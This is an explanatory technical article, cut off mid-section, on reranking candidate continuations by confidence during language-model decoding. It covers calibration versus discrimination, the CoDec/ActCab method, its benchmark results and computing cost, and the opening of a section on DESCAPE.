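# Reranking candidate continuations by confidence during decoding: gains in factual accuracy and the computing cost

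## Choosing between possible continuations while a model writes

Confidence-based reranking aims to make a language model's statements true more often without retraining the model. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and at most points several continuations are plausible. A reranking method has the model produce a few of them, scores each by its estimated likelihood of being correct, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The methods differ in how much text they compare at a time and how they obtain the score. They all take extra computing time because the model also has to produce the continuations that are discarded.

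### From probabilities to text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. One run of the model over the text so far, a forward pass, yields a raw score $z_v$ (a logit) for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

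The program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The main stage of training fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that nothing in this objective refers to the world. A high probability therefore means that a continuation is typical of the training text, and typical continuations are often but not always true.

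*Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang, 2024) uses the question "Where did the Pilgrims first land?" as an example. The correct answer is Provincetown, at the tip of Cape Cod, where the Mayflower anchored some weeks before it reached Plymouth, the popular answer. To illustrate with invented numbers, and counting each place name as one token, a model might give Plymouth a probability of 0.60 and Provincetown 0.30, and spread the remaining 0.10 thinly over all other tokens.

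Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it answers Plymouth on every run. Plain sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it answers Provincetown three times in ten. Two common settings adjust this draw, temperature and top-p. Temperature, $\tau$, divides every logit before the softmax. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, explains that sampling approaches greedy decoding as $\tau$ goes to zero and choosing uniformly at random as it goes to infinity. At $\tau = 0.5$, Plymouth's probability rises to about 0.80 and Provincetown's falls to about 0.20. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 keeps both towns, while 0.5 keeps only Plymouth.

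Beam search keeps a few partial answers at once, extends each by every possible token, and retains the extensions with the highest total probability. With a beam of two, it keeps both Plymouth (probability 0.6) and Provincetown (0.3) after the first step. If the best continuation after Plymouth has probability 0.4 and the best one after Provincetown has 0.9, the totals are 0.24 and 0.27, so Provincetown now ranks first. Its total is higher because the words that follow it are more predictable, which isn't necessarily related to where the ship anchored.

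Two further methods work on finished answers. Best-of-N samples N of them and returns the one that scores highest under some scoring rule. Self-consistency also samples several but returns the most common final answer. If ten samples contain six Plymouths and three Provincetowns, self-consistency returns Plymouth, while best-of-N can return Provincetown, provided the scoring rule puts one of those three on top. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, write down a weighted vote that covers both cases. For answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ with scores $s(y_i)$, it returns

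$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} s(y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = a]$$

where the indicator is 1 if answer $y_i$ ends in $a$ and 0 otherwise. Equal scores make this a majority vote. If nearly every sample ends in a different answer, it becomes best-of-N.

Switching from one probability-based decoding method to another does not reliably make a model more accurate. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested several such methods on Llama 2-Chat 7B, an open chat model from Meta, and used GPT-4 to check the facts. On biomedical questions, 69.1% of greedy answers contained a false statement, compared with 73.1% for beam search and 79.7% for top-p sampling. On finance questions, greedy decoding was the worst of the three, at 69.4%, and beam search was the best, at 59.5%. Results like these are a reason to look for a score that tracks truth more closely than probability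 does.

### How an early error spreads

Once a token is in the text, the model conditions everything after it on that token. An answer that opens with "Plymouth" will probably go on to mention Plymouth Rock and December 1620.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions that they expected no model to settle in a single forward pass, such as whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 began its response with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time and ChatGPT about 98%, and these initial answers were often wrong. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave a false factorisation, 13 × 745, as justification. In a fresh session, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. Across the three question sets, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false supporting claims as incorrect when they were presented separately,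 and GPT-4 identified 87%.

Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 left the error rates about as high. Zhang and colleagues argued that top-p sampling could only make them worse, because it narrows the choice of tokens and so makes the model more likely to commit to an answer immediately. They thought beam search might help by keeping a partial answer that had not yet committed, but OpenAI's interface did not offer it. Asking the models to reason first greatly reduced the errors. Many current models do this by default, so committing too early is less of a problem than it was.

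The pattern persists in longer texts. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked each claim in long answers from the open Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with eight billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The excess remained within answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so hard topics do not explain all of it. Research agents, which search and write over many steps, can show a similar pattern. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examined Gemini and OpenAI agents and found that more than 57% of the errors that caused later ones occurred in the first third of the run.

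Chakrabarti's measurements also suggest that a score based on the model's own probabilities has the best chance of catching an error at the first false claim in a run. The model's uncertainty, measured as the spread of its next-token probabilities, jumps at the start of a false claim and drops by half within one token. A test that compares the meanings of several samples gave a 28 to 34% weaker signal for later false claims in the run than for the first.

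In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 wrong answers to questions about obscure facts, replaced the first wrong fact with the right one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and when asked the question on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases. So errors do spread, but the models mostly lacked the correct facts for these questions. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had chosen claims that the models could check.

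Cheng and colleagues separate answers that a model could have got right from those it could not. This distinction matters for reranking because a good score can select the correct answer, Provincetown, only if the model sometimes generates it. Otherwise, the best any score can select is a vaguer answer or a refusal.

### The procedure and the size of the step

Nearly all the methods follow one loop:

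1. From the text so far, draw K candidates for the next stretch.
2. Compute a confidence score for each candidate.
3. Keep the best one (or the best few) and discard the others.
4. Append what remains and repeat until the answer ends.

A decoding step is the stretch of text a method generates before choosing between continuations. It can be a token, a sentence, a whole answer or a length in between. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), similarly distinguishes algorithms that choose tokens from algorithms that work on partial or full sequences.

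A method that chooses between individual tokens can compare "Plymouth" with "Provincetown" before either enters the text. CoDec, by Liu and colleagues, does this with seven candidate tokens and a trained confidence estimate. However, most tokens don't express a factual claim, so if the candidates are "They" and "The", the score has to be based on a prediction of the text that would follow each one.

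A sentence such as "They first landed at Provincetown in November 1620" makes a claim that a method can reject before the next sentence builds on it. Scoring a whole answer uses the most information, but by then any early error has already shaped the rest of the candidate. Longer answers are also more likely to contain errors. If an answer contains twenty claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, only 12% of answers are free of error, and best-of-N may have no error-free candidate to choose.

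There is still a case for waiting before scoring a continuation. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied five reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. The model's certainty early in a response indicated how hard the question was. It gave little information about whether that particular response was right, and most of that information came near the end. The result may not carry over from long calculations to factual prose, but it is a reason not to expect much from a score based only on the first few tokens.

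### Where a confidence score comes from

The confidence score that takes the least extra computation uses the probabilities the model has already computed. For an answer of n tokens, this is usually their geometric mean, $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$, which avoids penalizing long answers just for their length. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, instead look at the shape of the distribution, where one token far more probable than the rest suggests confidence and five tokens with similar probabilities suggest a guess. Both scores also depend on wording, because "Provincetown", "At Provincetown" and "Cape Cod" split the probability of nearly the same answer. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, symbols and punctuation get higher certainty than ordinary words, and later pieces of a word get higher certainty than the first, so an answer full of numbers can look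 confident for that reason alone.

Another way to measure confidence is to have the model rate its confidence in its answer, for example from 0 to 100. A variant, P(True), involves asking the model whether the answer is correct and using the probability it assigns to "yes" (or to the digit 1) as the score. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra work at about twenty prompt tokens and one generated token per answer. This is small compared with a long chain of reasoning but large compared with a single candidate token.

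Measuring agreement between samples doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked the same factual question three times. Such disagreement is a fair sign that a model is guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because a popular misconception also produces agreement, as when six of the ten samples answered Plymouth.

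A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers train it on answers already marked right or wrong. Liu and colleagues use a probe with a single linear layer, which adds almost nothing to the size of the model. However, it requires the marked examples and access to the model's internals, which companies that sell their models through an interface generally do not provide.

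Finally, a second model can evaluate the candidates. Gupta and colleagues' system turns each key fact in a text into a question, has the same model or another one answer it, and compares the answers. If a second model has more factual knowledge than the one that wrote the text, any improvement comes partly from that knowledge and partly from better choosing.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge confidence scores by two properties that are easy to confuse. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of being right: of all the answers with a confidence of 0.7, about 70% should be correct. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into ten bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

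$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_i) - \mathrm{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_i)$ is the share of correct answers in bin $i$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_i)$ their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct items above incorrect ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

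Reranking needs a score that discriminates among candidates for the same question, and even a perfectly calibrated score may not do this. The following example combines ones from Taubenfeld and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues. Two questions have ten candidate answers each. Nine are right for "What is the capital of Australia?", but only one is right for the Pilgrims question. Score A gives 0.9 to every answer to the Australian question and 0.1 to every answer to the Pilgrims question, so it is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank the answers to either one. Score B gives 0.02 to every right answer and 0.01 to every wrong one, so it ranks them correctly despite being poorly calibrated.

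| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.485 |
| AUROC, both questions pooled | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| AUROC within each question | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Chance that the top-scoring answer is right: Australia | 90% | 100% |
| Chance that the top-scoring answer is right: Pilgrims | 10% | 100% |

Score A is perfectly calibrated and has a high pooled AUROC, but it gives every candidate for a question the same number, so picking by it is the same as picking at random. No rescaling can fix this. Score B is badly calibrated, but the candidate it scores highest is always correct. Mapping 0.02 to 1 and 0.01 to 0 would fix its calibration without changing the order of the candidates.

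Real scores show the same split in a milder form. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four scores on nine models and four sets of reasoning questions, after rescaling each score for calibration. Asking the model for a plain 0 or 1 gave the lowest ECE, 0.005. But when they paired a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, that score was higher for the correct one only 52.2% of the time. P(True) had a higher ECE, 0.030, but was higher for the correct response 62.3% of the time and was more useful for weighting votes. Zhou and colleagues found that in all five models they tested, all four certainty measures separated easy questions from hard ones better than they separated right responses from wrong ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, using certainty to choose between responses to the same question was close to chance.

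So a large drop in ECE alone is no reason to expect better reranking. Even picking the right response 62.3% of the time is only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance.

### The benchmarks

Papers on this topic repeatedly use four tests of factual accuracy. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite a popular misconception, such as which subjects Einstein failed at school. TriviaQA contains trivia questions with short answers. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google's search engine. FActScore splits longer texts, usually biographies, into single facts and measures the share that an outside source supports.

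TruthfulQA counts a refusal as truthful, so a model that replied "I have no comments" to everything would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Researchers therefore also measure how often answers are informative and multiply the two rates to get True\*Info. A model that is truthful 80% of the time and informative 50% of the time scores 40%. FActScore has a related weakness, since a text with a few safe facts can score higher than a more detailed one. When a reranking method raises either score, it is worth checking whether the model became more accurate or just said less.

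### Uncertainty-aware beam search

That problem was already visible in the work that started this line of research. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, studied systems that write captions for photographs and found that the more uncertain a system was about a word, the more often the word named something not in the picture. *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination In Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2023) credits them as the first to explore that connection. Their remedy was to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the score that beam search maximises:

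$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ a partial caption, $u$ its accumulated uncertainty and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary beam search.

Xiao and Wang estimated the uncertainty from five separately trained copies of the captioning model. This let them distinguish cases where each copy spreads its probability over many words from cases where each copy is sure but they disagree. Penalising disagreement worked better. At the heaviest weight, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, but the captions also mentioned fewer objects, 6,493 instead of 7,328. On those figures, the penalty removed about 170 false mentions and about 670 correct ones. When they penalised the spread within each copy instead, 28.4% of the captions at the heaviest weight were generic, along the lines of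 "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

In a second test, the systems described tables from Wikipedia, and human judges rated 100 descriptions at each setting. A light penalty raised the share of faithful descriptions from 79% to 84% but lowered the share of fluent ones from 92% to 83%. Doubling the penalty lowered faithfulness to 80% and fluency to 73%.

Later versions try to make up for what the penalty loses. *HaloProbe* (2026), also a captioning method, trains an estimator to predict whether each object a caption mentions is in the picture. Its beam search then lowers a candidate's score for probable errors and raises it for probable correct mentions, with an adjustable weight between the two, so that simply leaving things out no longer improves a caption's score.

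## CoDec: scoring seven possible next tokens with a trained confidence estimate

At each step of an answer, CoDec chooses one of the seven most probable next tokens, partly by probability but mostly by a confidence score. The score comes from ActCab, a probe that Liu and colleagues trained on answers marked right or wrong. ActCab is a more direct attempt to favour correct statements than Xiao and Wang's captioning penalty, which only measured how unsure a system was.

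### Training ActCab

ActCab is a single linear layer. For each token of an answer, it reads the vector of activations that the language model's last layer produces. It averages these vectors over the whole answer and turns the average into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\mathbf{W}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\mathbf{h}_i + B\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens, $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the activation vector for token $i$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts only $\mathbf{W}$ and $B$. In Llama2-7b each vector has 4,096 entries, so ActCab has 4,097 adjustable numbers, compared with about seven billion in the model. Training takes less than an hour on one graphics processor (GPU).

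The training examples are the model's own answers. Liu and colleagues sampled four for each training question and graded them. They counted a short answer as correct if it had enough word overlap with the reference answer. For TruthfulQA and WikiQA (search queries with answers from Wikipedia), where answers are full sentences, they asked GPT-4 whether the model's answer meant the same as the reference.

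The obvious training target is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Liu and colleagues argue that such labels push the probe towards extreme confidence, so they replaced them with softer ones:

1. Split the graded answers into K groups. Train K classifiers, each on all the groups but one, and use each to estimate confidence for the group it did not see.
2. Sort all the answers into ten bins by estimated confidence.
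3. Give every answer in a bin the same new label, namely the share of answers in that bin that are correct.
4. Train the final classifier to match these labels, minimising the squared difference.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that 200 answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 and only 120 of them are correct. All 200 then get the label 0.6, which teaches the final classifier to lower its confidence in answers like these. This trains ActCab to be calibrated, but the labels no longer distinguish correct answers from wrong ones within each bin.

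### Calibration and ranking

With Llama2-7b, ActCab had an average calibration error (ECE) of 0.054 across five sets of questions. The next best method was LitCab (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023), at 0.089. LitCab trains a linear layer to adjust the logit of every token in the vocabulary, then computes confidence from the adjusted probabilities. The plain geometric mean of the token probabilities had an error of 0.118. Self-consistency, which samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning and bases confidence on the largest group, had an error of 0.125.

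A low calibration error does not guarantee a useful ranking. Liu and colleagues do not report AUROC, but they do report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and the score depends on discrimination as well as calibration.

ActCab's lead is much less clear on the Brier score. It averaged 0.172, against 0.199 for LitCab, but WikiQA accounts for about four fifths of the difference. On Natural Questions ActCab scored 0.179, worse than both LitCab (0.169) and self-consistency (0.163). On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, it scored 0.205, no better than the geometric mean of the token probabilities (0.203). Consistent with the example above, the soft labels cut the average calibration error by a third, from 0.080 to 0.054, but only improved the average Brier score from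 0.177 to 0.172.

Even the WikiQA result, 0.104, may not mean much. In a separate experiment with sampled answers, Llama2-7b got only 11% of WikiQA questions right. If accuracy was similar in the calibration test, always predicting 0.11 would have given a Brier score of about 0.10. The figures for the competing methods also match those in the *LitCab* paper to the third decimal, so they may be based on a different set of sampled answers.

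### Choosing each token

CoDec uses ActCab while the answer is still being written. At each step it does the following:

1. Run the model on the text so far and take the seven tokens with the highest probabilities.
2. Append each candidate to the text separately, and run the model on each version to get the candidate's activation vector $\mathbf{h}^*$.
3. Score each candidate $y^*$ by combining its probability with the probe's output:

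$$s(y^*) = 0.3\,p(y^* \mid \text{text so far}) + 0.7\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}\cdot\mathbf{h}^* + B)$$

4. Keep the candidate with the highest score and continue from there.

Liu and colleagues chose the weight of 0.3 using questions they had held out from training. For the Pilgrims question, take the earlier probabilities of 0.6 for Plymouth and 0.3 for Provincetown, and suppose that ActCab's confidence is 0.4 for Plymouth and 0.8 for Provincetown (all four numbers are invented):

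| Candidate | Probability | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plymouth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46 |
| Provincetown | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.65 |

Provincetown wins although the model gives it half the probability of its rival. With these weights, a candidate can overcome a gap in probability if its lead in confidence is more than 0.43 times as large. Provincetown is 0.3 behind in probability, so a confidence lead of 0.13, far smaller than its actual lead, would have been enough. A token with almost no probability can displace a near-certain one if its confidence is about 0.43 higher, so the limit of seven candidates is important for keeping the text sensible.

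Picking the best-scoring token each time does not guarantee an answer with high confidence overall, so CoDec also generates an ordinary greedy answer and uses ActCab to compute the confidence of both finished answers. CoDec returns its own answer if that has the higher confidence, and the greedy answer otherwise.

This last step is a best-of-N selection with N equal to two. It is also the only step where CoDec applies the probe to what it was trained on, the average over a complete answer. Liu and colleagues do not report how often CoDec falls back on the greedy answer, or how well either stage works alone. Some of the improvement could therefore come from choosing between two finished answers rather than from scoring tokens.

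### Results on three Llama models

Liu and colleagues compared CoDec with greedy decoding on three open models from Meta, with five example questions and answers in each prompt. The table shows the change from greedy decoding to CoDec. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for TruthfulQA, where they are True\*Info.

| Question set | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
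| TruthfulQA | 27.5 → 41.1 | 28.6 → 39.9 | 25.0 → 37.8 |
| Natural Questions | 32.8 → 35.0 | 39.0 → 39.6 | 38.4 → 38.7 |
| TriviaQA | 68.9 → 69.9 | 76.8 → 75.8 | 73.7 → 74.5 |
| SciQ | 64.8 → 63.9 | 70.5 → 71.1 | 72.6 → 72.5 |
| WikiQA | 23.1 → 23.1 | 30.0 → 29.6 | 25.9 → 26.3 |

The gains on TruthfulQA are large for every model, but the other benchmarks show little change. In the twelve other comparisons, scores rose in seven, fell in four and stayed the same in one, with an average gain of 0.3 percentage points. The largest gain, on Natural Questions with Llama2-7b, was 22 more correct answers out of 1,000. The paper averages three runs but gives no error margins, so most of the smaller changes could be noise.

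Liu and colleagues say the pattern depends on whether the model has learned the relevant facts. TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions, and a model has probably seen the correct facts as well as the myths during training. For a question about which subjects Einstein failed at school, greedy decoding gave maths and physics, while CoDec's answer was that there is no evidence he failed any. The researchers say SciQ's questions more often require facts the model hasn't learned, which a confidence score can't supply. When the question was how tall mid-ocean ridges can be, greedy decoding gave 10,000 metres and CoDec gave 1,000, but the reference answer is about two kilometres. Both methods gave iron as the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, but the correct answer is aluminium.

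Missing knowledge must be part of the explanation, but not all of it. With greedy decoding, Llama2-7b answered 65% of the SciQ questions correctly but only 33% of Natural Questions, so it seems to know fewer of the facts needed for Natural Questions, where CoDec helped. The SciQ result may also be explained by ActCab's Brier score, which was no better there than that of the token probabilities that greedy decoding already uses.

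Liu and colleagues also tested two methods that change the model's activations as it writes. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) and Representation Engineering (RepE) both look for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, and push the model along it. On TruthfulQA with Llama2-7b, ITI scored 27.0 and RepE scored 24.3, both slightly below greedy decoding. CoDec leaves the activations alone and only changes which token the program picks. The researchers attribute CoDec's steadier results to this difference.

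### Truthful answers and refusals

The TruthfulQA prompt encouraged refusals by telling the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Refusals count as truthful, so subtracting the share of refusals from the share of truthful answers gives the share of questions the model answered truthfully without refusing.

For Llama2-7b, truthfulness rose from 30.2% to 46.9% and informativeness fell from 91.0% to 87.6%. By this calculation, the share of all questions with true and informative answers rose from 21.2% to 34.5%. It rose similarly for the other two models, from 21.2% to 32.4% and from 16.2% to 31.7%. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from the models giving more answers that were both true and informative.

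In that experiment, the wrong answers in the training data came from the language models. Liu and colleagues ran a second version with correct and incorrect answers written by people, as in the original ITI work, and used the ITI prompt. With Llama2-7b, truthfulness rose from 42.4% to 77.2%, while informativeness fell from 91.4% to 72.6%. The model declined to answer 27% of the questions, up from 9%, and these extra refusals accounted for more than half of the rise in truthfulness.

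True\*Info still rose from 38.8 to 56.0, but this product makes a method that refuses often look better, because refusals raise the truthfulness score, one of its two factors. The share of questions with a true and informative answer rose from 33.8% to 49.8%. This substantial gain is close to the one in the first experiment, but it came with many more refusals, so a user who wants every question answered would not value the two gains equally.

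ITI's results varied much more in this version. It raised Llama2-13b's True\*Info from 32.9 to 41.7 but lowered Llama3-8b's from 47.7 to 32.3. CoDec raised all three models' scores to between 56 and 60.

### Choosing among four whole answers

A simpler way to use ActCab is to sample several whole answers and keep the one with the highest confidence score. Liu and colleagues tried this method, which they call selective generation, with four samples. For all three models, it scored 4.4 to 14.3 points below greedy decoding on every question set except TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, Llama2-7b fell from 68.9% to 56.4%.

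These losses could come from the sampling even if ActCab chose well. Each sampled answer includes random draws, and drawing an unlikely token can replace a correct name with a wrong one. If the probe chooses better than chance, the average sampled answer was even less accurate than the ones it selected. How much sampling reduces accuracy depends on the temperature, which Liu and colleagues do not state. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), six of thirteen models lost 17 to 38 points on a demanding multiple-choice test between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, and the others lost at most 10.

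The evaluation lacks a baseline that picks an answer at random from the samples. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) included one in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, where they used a similar probe to select from 30 sampled answers. They also compared the probe with greedy decoding and a majority vote.

Orgad and colleagues also tested the probe on a version of the open model Mistral-7b that had been instruction-tuned, or further trained to follow requests. The probe improved accuracy on all three tasks they examined, sometimes by 30 to 40 points on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. It helped very little on trivia questions that the model usually answered correctly. Selecting whole answers with a probe can therefore improve accuracy, but only if the probe gains more accuracy than sampling loses.

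The TruthfulQA result is also weaker than it looks, because the higher True\*Info scores of both Llama 2 models came from refusals. Selecting from four samples raised Llama2-7b's True\*Info from 27.5 to 30.6, but its share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 21.2% to 19.3%. That share also fell for Llama2-13b, from 21.2% to 19.5%, and rose only for Llama3-8b, from 16.2% to 21.0%.

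CoDec draws no random samples, so it avoids the accuracy lost to sampling, which explains some of its advantage over selective generation. Liu and colleagues did not compare it with voting, although they used self-consistency as a calibration baseline. A vote over seven or eight sampled answers would have been a natural comparison, because running seven candidates at each step takes roughly as much computation as generating seven answers in parallel.

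There is some evidence that voting would have been competitive. Liu, Khalifa and Wang had measured Llama2-7b's accuracy on the half of the questions where each method was most confident. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was 40.5% using agreement between ten samples, compared with 31.4% using either LitCab or the unadjusted token probabilities. On WikiQA, it was 62.8% using agreement and 39.7% using LitCab. These results are only suggestive because they compare confidence between different questions, not between candidates for the same question.

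### Speed

On one A100, a data-centre GPU, Llama2-7b produced 29.07 tokens per second with greedy decoding and 24.76 with CoDec, a reduction of about 15%. Two techniques keep the slowdown this small even though CoDec examines seven versions of the text at every step.

The GPU processes all seven candidates as a batch in one forward pass. For a small batch, most of the time is spent reading the model's parameters from memory, which happens once per pass regardless of the number of candidates. The pass that produces the chosen token's activation vector also yields the probabilities for the token after it, so each step of CoDec takes one batched pass, just as each step of greedy decoding takes one ordinary pass. The total arithmetic is still about seven times as large, which matters more on a server that is already busy with other requests.

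Liu and colleagues do not say whether the 24.76 tokens per second includes the greedy answer that CoDec needs for its final comparison. A rough calculation suggests it doesn't, at least if the program generates the two answers one after the other. At the measured speeds, a greedy token takes 34.4 milliseconds and a CoDec token takes 40.4. If the 40.4 milliseconds covered both answers, only six would remain for CoDec's own pass through the model, far less than a greedy step takes.

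If the reported time leaves out the greedy answer and both answers have the same length, each token of the final answer takes 74.8 milliseconds, or 13.4 tokens per second, less than half the speed of greedy decoding. An efficient program could avoid most of this delay by generating the greedy answer in the same batch, as an eighth version of the text, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

### From whole answers to single tokens

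ActCab learned from vectors averaged over complete answers, but CoDec applies it to the vector of one token in an unfinished answer. This change is small for Natural Questions, SciQ and TriviaQA. Their reference answers average about two tokens, according to Liu, Khalifa and Wang, so one token is often half the answer or all of it. The change is larger for the other two question sets, TruthfulQA and WikiQA, where reference answers average 35.5 and 25.7 tokens.

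The information a probe uses is also spread unevenly over an answer. Orgad and colleagues found it concentrated in the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA with the instruction-tuned Mistral model, a probe reading the last of these tokens had an AUROC of 0.85, while one reading the final token of the response had 0.71. A probe is therefore better suited to choosing between "Plymouth" and "Provincetown" than between "They" and "The". The last token of the exact answer was also more informative than the first. This is a disadvantage for CoDec when a name consists of several tokens, because it has to choose the first token before the rest exist.

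Research on reward-guided generation has run into the same problem. These methods choose tokens using a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) argues that a reward model trained only on full texts may not score partial ones properly. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) points out a flaw in the obvious remedy of training on partial texts. The training data usually contain only one or a few continuations of each opening, so a good opening can get a low score because of how those texts ended. If the only training answer that begins with "Provincetown" goes on to give the wrong year, a probe would learn to give "Provincetown" a low score.

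CoDec still gained most on TruthfulQA, where the mismatch is greatest. This may be because the probe learned the typical form of a correct answer. TruthfulQA questions invite a false belief, so true answers often deny it. CoDec's answer about Einstein begins with "There is no evidence", and a reference answer about which language all Europeans speak begins with "There's no single language". A probe could learn to favour "There" as an opening without any information about Einstein or Europe. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the large gains they found on TruthfulQA and the small ones elsewhere.

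### Training and testing on the same kind of question

This possible shortcut matters because Liu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each question set. For TruthfulQA, they trained the probe on 397 of the 817 questions and tested it on the other 420, which were written in the same way and for the same purpose. Someone who uses CoDec in a general assistant would not know in advance what kinds of questions people will ask.

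Evidence is mixed on how well probes carry over to other questions. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes often did better than chance, but rarely better than a score based on the token probabilities alone. Transfer worked best between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions.

A change in writing style alone can weaken a probe. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on textbook-style medical questions lost an average of 0.095 in AUROC on three other styles of writing. More encouragingly, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on factual statements also worked on multiple-choice questions and summaries, generally better when the prompt contained examples.

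*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) is the closest test of this problem during decoding. It covers 15 methods, though not CoDec. One is a small trained adapter that adjusts the model's choice of tokens. One version of the adapter, trained on TruthfulQA material that included 27% of the test questions, gained 7.5 points on that benchmark, while another, trained on a different dataset, lost 2.0 points, a change small enough to be chance. The two versions also generated answers differently, so Sun does not attribute the whole gap to the training data.

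Sun's study raises a further doubt about how much room for improvement is left in instruction-tuned models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned relative of the Llama3-8b model that CoDec used, gave true and informative answers to 61.1% of the TruthfulQA questions with greedy decoding, though this fell to 39.4% when GPT-6 Astra judged the same answers. The 61.1% figure is not directly comparable with CoDec's scores, but Liu and colleagues tested only base models, which lack the instruction training that chat assistants receive and started much lower.

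## DESCAPE: scoring candidates without running the model on each one

*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests token reranking on three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its method, DESCAPE, is a beam search that adjusts each candidate token's score according to how much the token's probability depends on certain layers of the model. DESCAPE uses a small probe to estimate this dependence for all candidates at once, whereas CoDec runs the model on each one. DESCAPE is based on the assumption that an unusually strong dependence on these layers is a sign of error, and its probe, unlike CoDec's, isn't trained on answers marked right or wrong.

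### Switching off seven layers

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) traced the recall of facts mainly to MLPs in the middle layers. Ryu and colleagues therefore set the outputs of seven consecutive MLPs to zero and measure how far the log-probability of a token $v$ drops:

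$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{off}}(v)$$

Here $p$ is the token's normal probability and $p_{\text{off}}$ is its probability with the seven MLPs switched off. If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.03, a factor of 20, the signal $\delta$ is about 3.0. If it stays the same, the signal is 0.

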